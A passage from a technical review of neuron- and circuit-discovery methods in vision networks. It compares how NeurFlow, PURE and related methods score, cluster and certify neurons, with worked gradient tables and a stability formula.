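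The choice of 50 patches has little effect on which neurons are identified as core. With anything from 30 to 190 patches, on average at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same. But even 190 patches are only the top 8 percent, and because the windows overlap, many may come from the same few photographs. In Oikarinen and Weng's ablation test, most of a neuron's effect came from lower activations than these, although the share could differ within a single category. *NeurFlow* lists its reliance on top activations as a limitation.

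Kwon and colleagues link two neurons only if they share top images. This makes their circuits easier to read, but it can exclude real connections. For example, an edge detector may contribute to a dog-head detector even if its own top images are all window blinds. The method also ignores inhibition, which is essential to the curve circuits.

### Gradients and influence

Gradients are popular because a computer can calculate them for all neurons together, whereas switching neurons off takes a separate run each time. The two methods can give different results, as the table below shows for two target neurons. A and B are earlier neurons. The first target is the one from the earlier example, with A at 4 and B at 2. The second has an additional ReLU between it and the earlier neurons, and either A or B at 1 is enough to activate it fully. For this target, A and B are both at 1.

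| Target | Gradient × activation (A, B) | Integrated gradients (A, B) | Drop when switched off alone (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A + B − 3) | 4, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Neither the plain gradient nor the switch-off test detects that A and B matter to the target that needs only one of them, even though removing both would silence that target. Switching off one neuron at a time is therefore also an imperfect standard when neurons can replace each other.

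In NeurFlow's tests, single neurons' scores correlated with the effect of removing them. The correlation was above 0.6 in every layer examined and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet-50, but it weakened as the researchers removed larger sets, up to 50 neurons. This is a limitation for a method about groups, because its group weights are sums of individual scores and so can't account for neurons that compensate for one another. Integrated gradients still did as well as or better than the other scoring methods tested.

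Gradients are less reliable in vision transformers. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the output for the right category survives when only the circuit remains intact, on a scale from 0 for an empty circuit to 100 for the whole network, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Units and gradients | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, plain | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
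| Neurons, corrected | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Directions, plain | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Directions, corrected | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The correction reduces noise by changing how gradients pass back through the network. Without it (first row), circuits of neurons did little better than random ones, which scored about 25. That poor result was largely due to the gradients rather than the neurons, at least in the supervised transformer. Directions still did clearly better than neurons after the correction. But as in the rating experiment, "neurons" means entries of the residual stream, so the table doesn't show how MLP neurons would compare.

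Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test connections one at a time instead of using gradients. They pair each photograph with a copy in which an image editor has painted out the object. They replace the signal on each connection with the signal from the copy, and drop the connection if the output hardly changes. In a supervised transformer, fewer than 10 percent of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on a category. A plain gradient method chose connections little better than chance, and a version with integrated gradients needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. The connections run between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so these circuits show the route a signal takes but don't identify the neurons that carry it.

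### Whether the clusters are in the network

NeurFlow chooses the number of semantic groups with the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so the search starts at two. Every neuron therefore gets at least two semantic groups, even if its 50 patches all show the same thing. The later clustering may merge these groups again, but won't necessarily. Kowal and colleagues use the same score to divide pictures into regions. The minimum of two could partly explain their finding that very different networks all end with about two concepts, typically object and background.

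PURE also splits every neuron, but Dreyer and colleagues measured whether the split helped. This can be hard to judge. For example, neuron 271 in their ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both are triangular. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a split would count as an improvement when measured with CLIP, even though it would divide one feature into two. Klindt and colleagues found that clustering can produce readable results even in an untrained network, but neither PURE nor NeurFlow was tested on one.

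Different methods select partly different neurons for a circuit. NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT both look for neurons critical to the final output. With sets of equal size, NeurFlow's core neurons overlapped by 72 to 79 percent with NeuronMCT's, but by only about half with NeuCEPT's. Żukowska and colleagues found differences even when they repeated their own method on new samples of the same category. Of the connections that appeared in at least one of the two circuits, 60 to 80 percent appeared in both, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the network has several partly redundant routes to the same answer, in which case there may be no single correct circuit.

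Some of the variation comes from the example pictures. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit-finding method many times on random subsets of the examples. They keep a neuron if it appears in nearly all the runs, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise leave it undecided. The number of changes to the example set that these decisions are guaranteed to survive, at a chosen level of confidence, is

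*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

where *p* is the chance of leaving out each picture, τ is now the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* at 0.9 and τ at 0.95, *r* is 5, so nobody could alter the decisions by adding, removing or swapping up to five pictures.

On unusual pictures, such as photographs from different settings, the stable circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41 percent fewer neurons. For "African crocodile", the procedure kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds. However, it can remove only neurons that were included because of chance features of the sampled photographs. If nearly every photograph of a bee has greenery behind it, the procedure will keep the neurons for green backgrounds as readily as those for bees.
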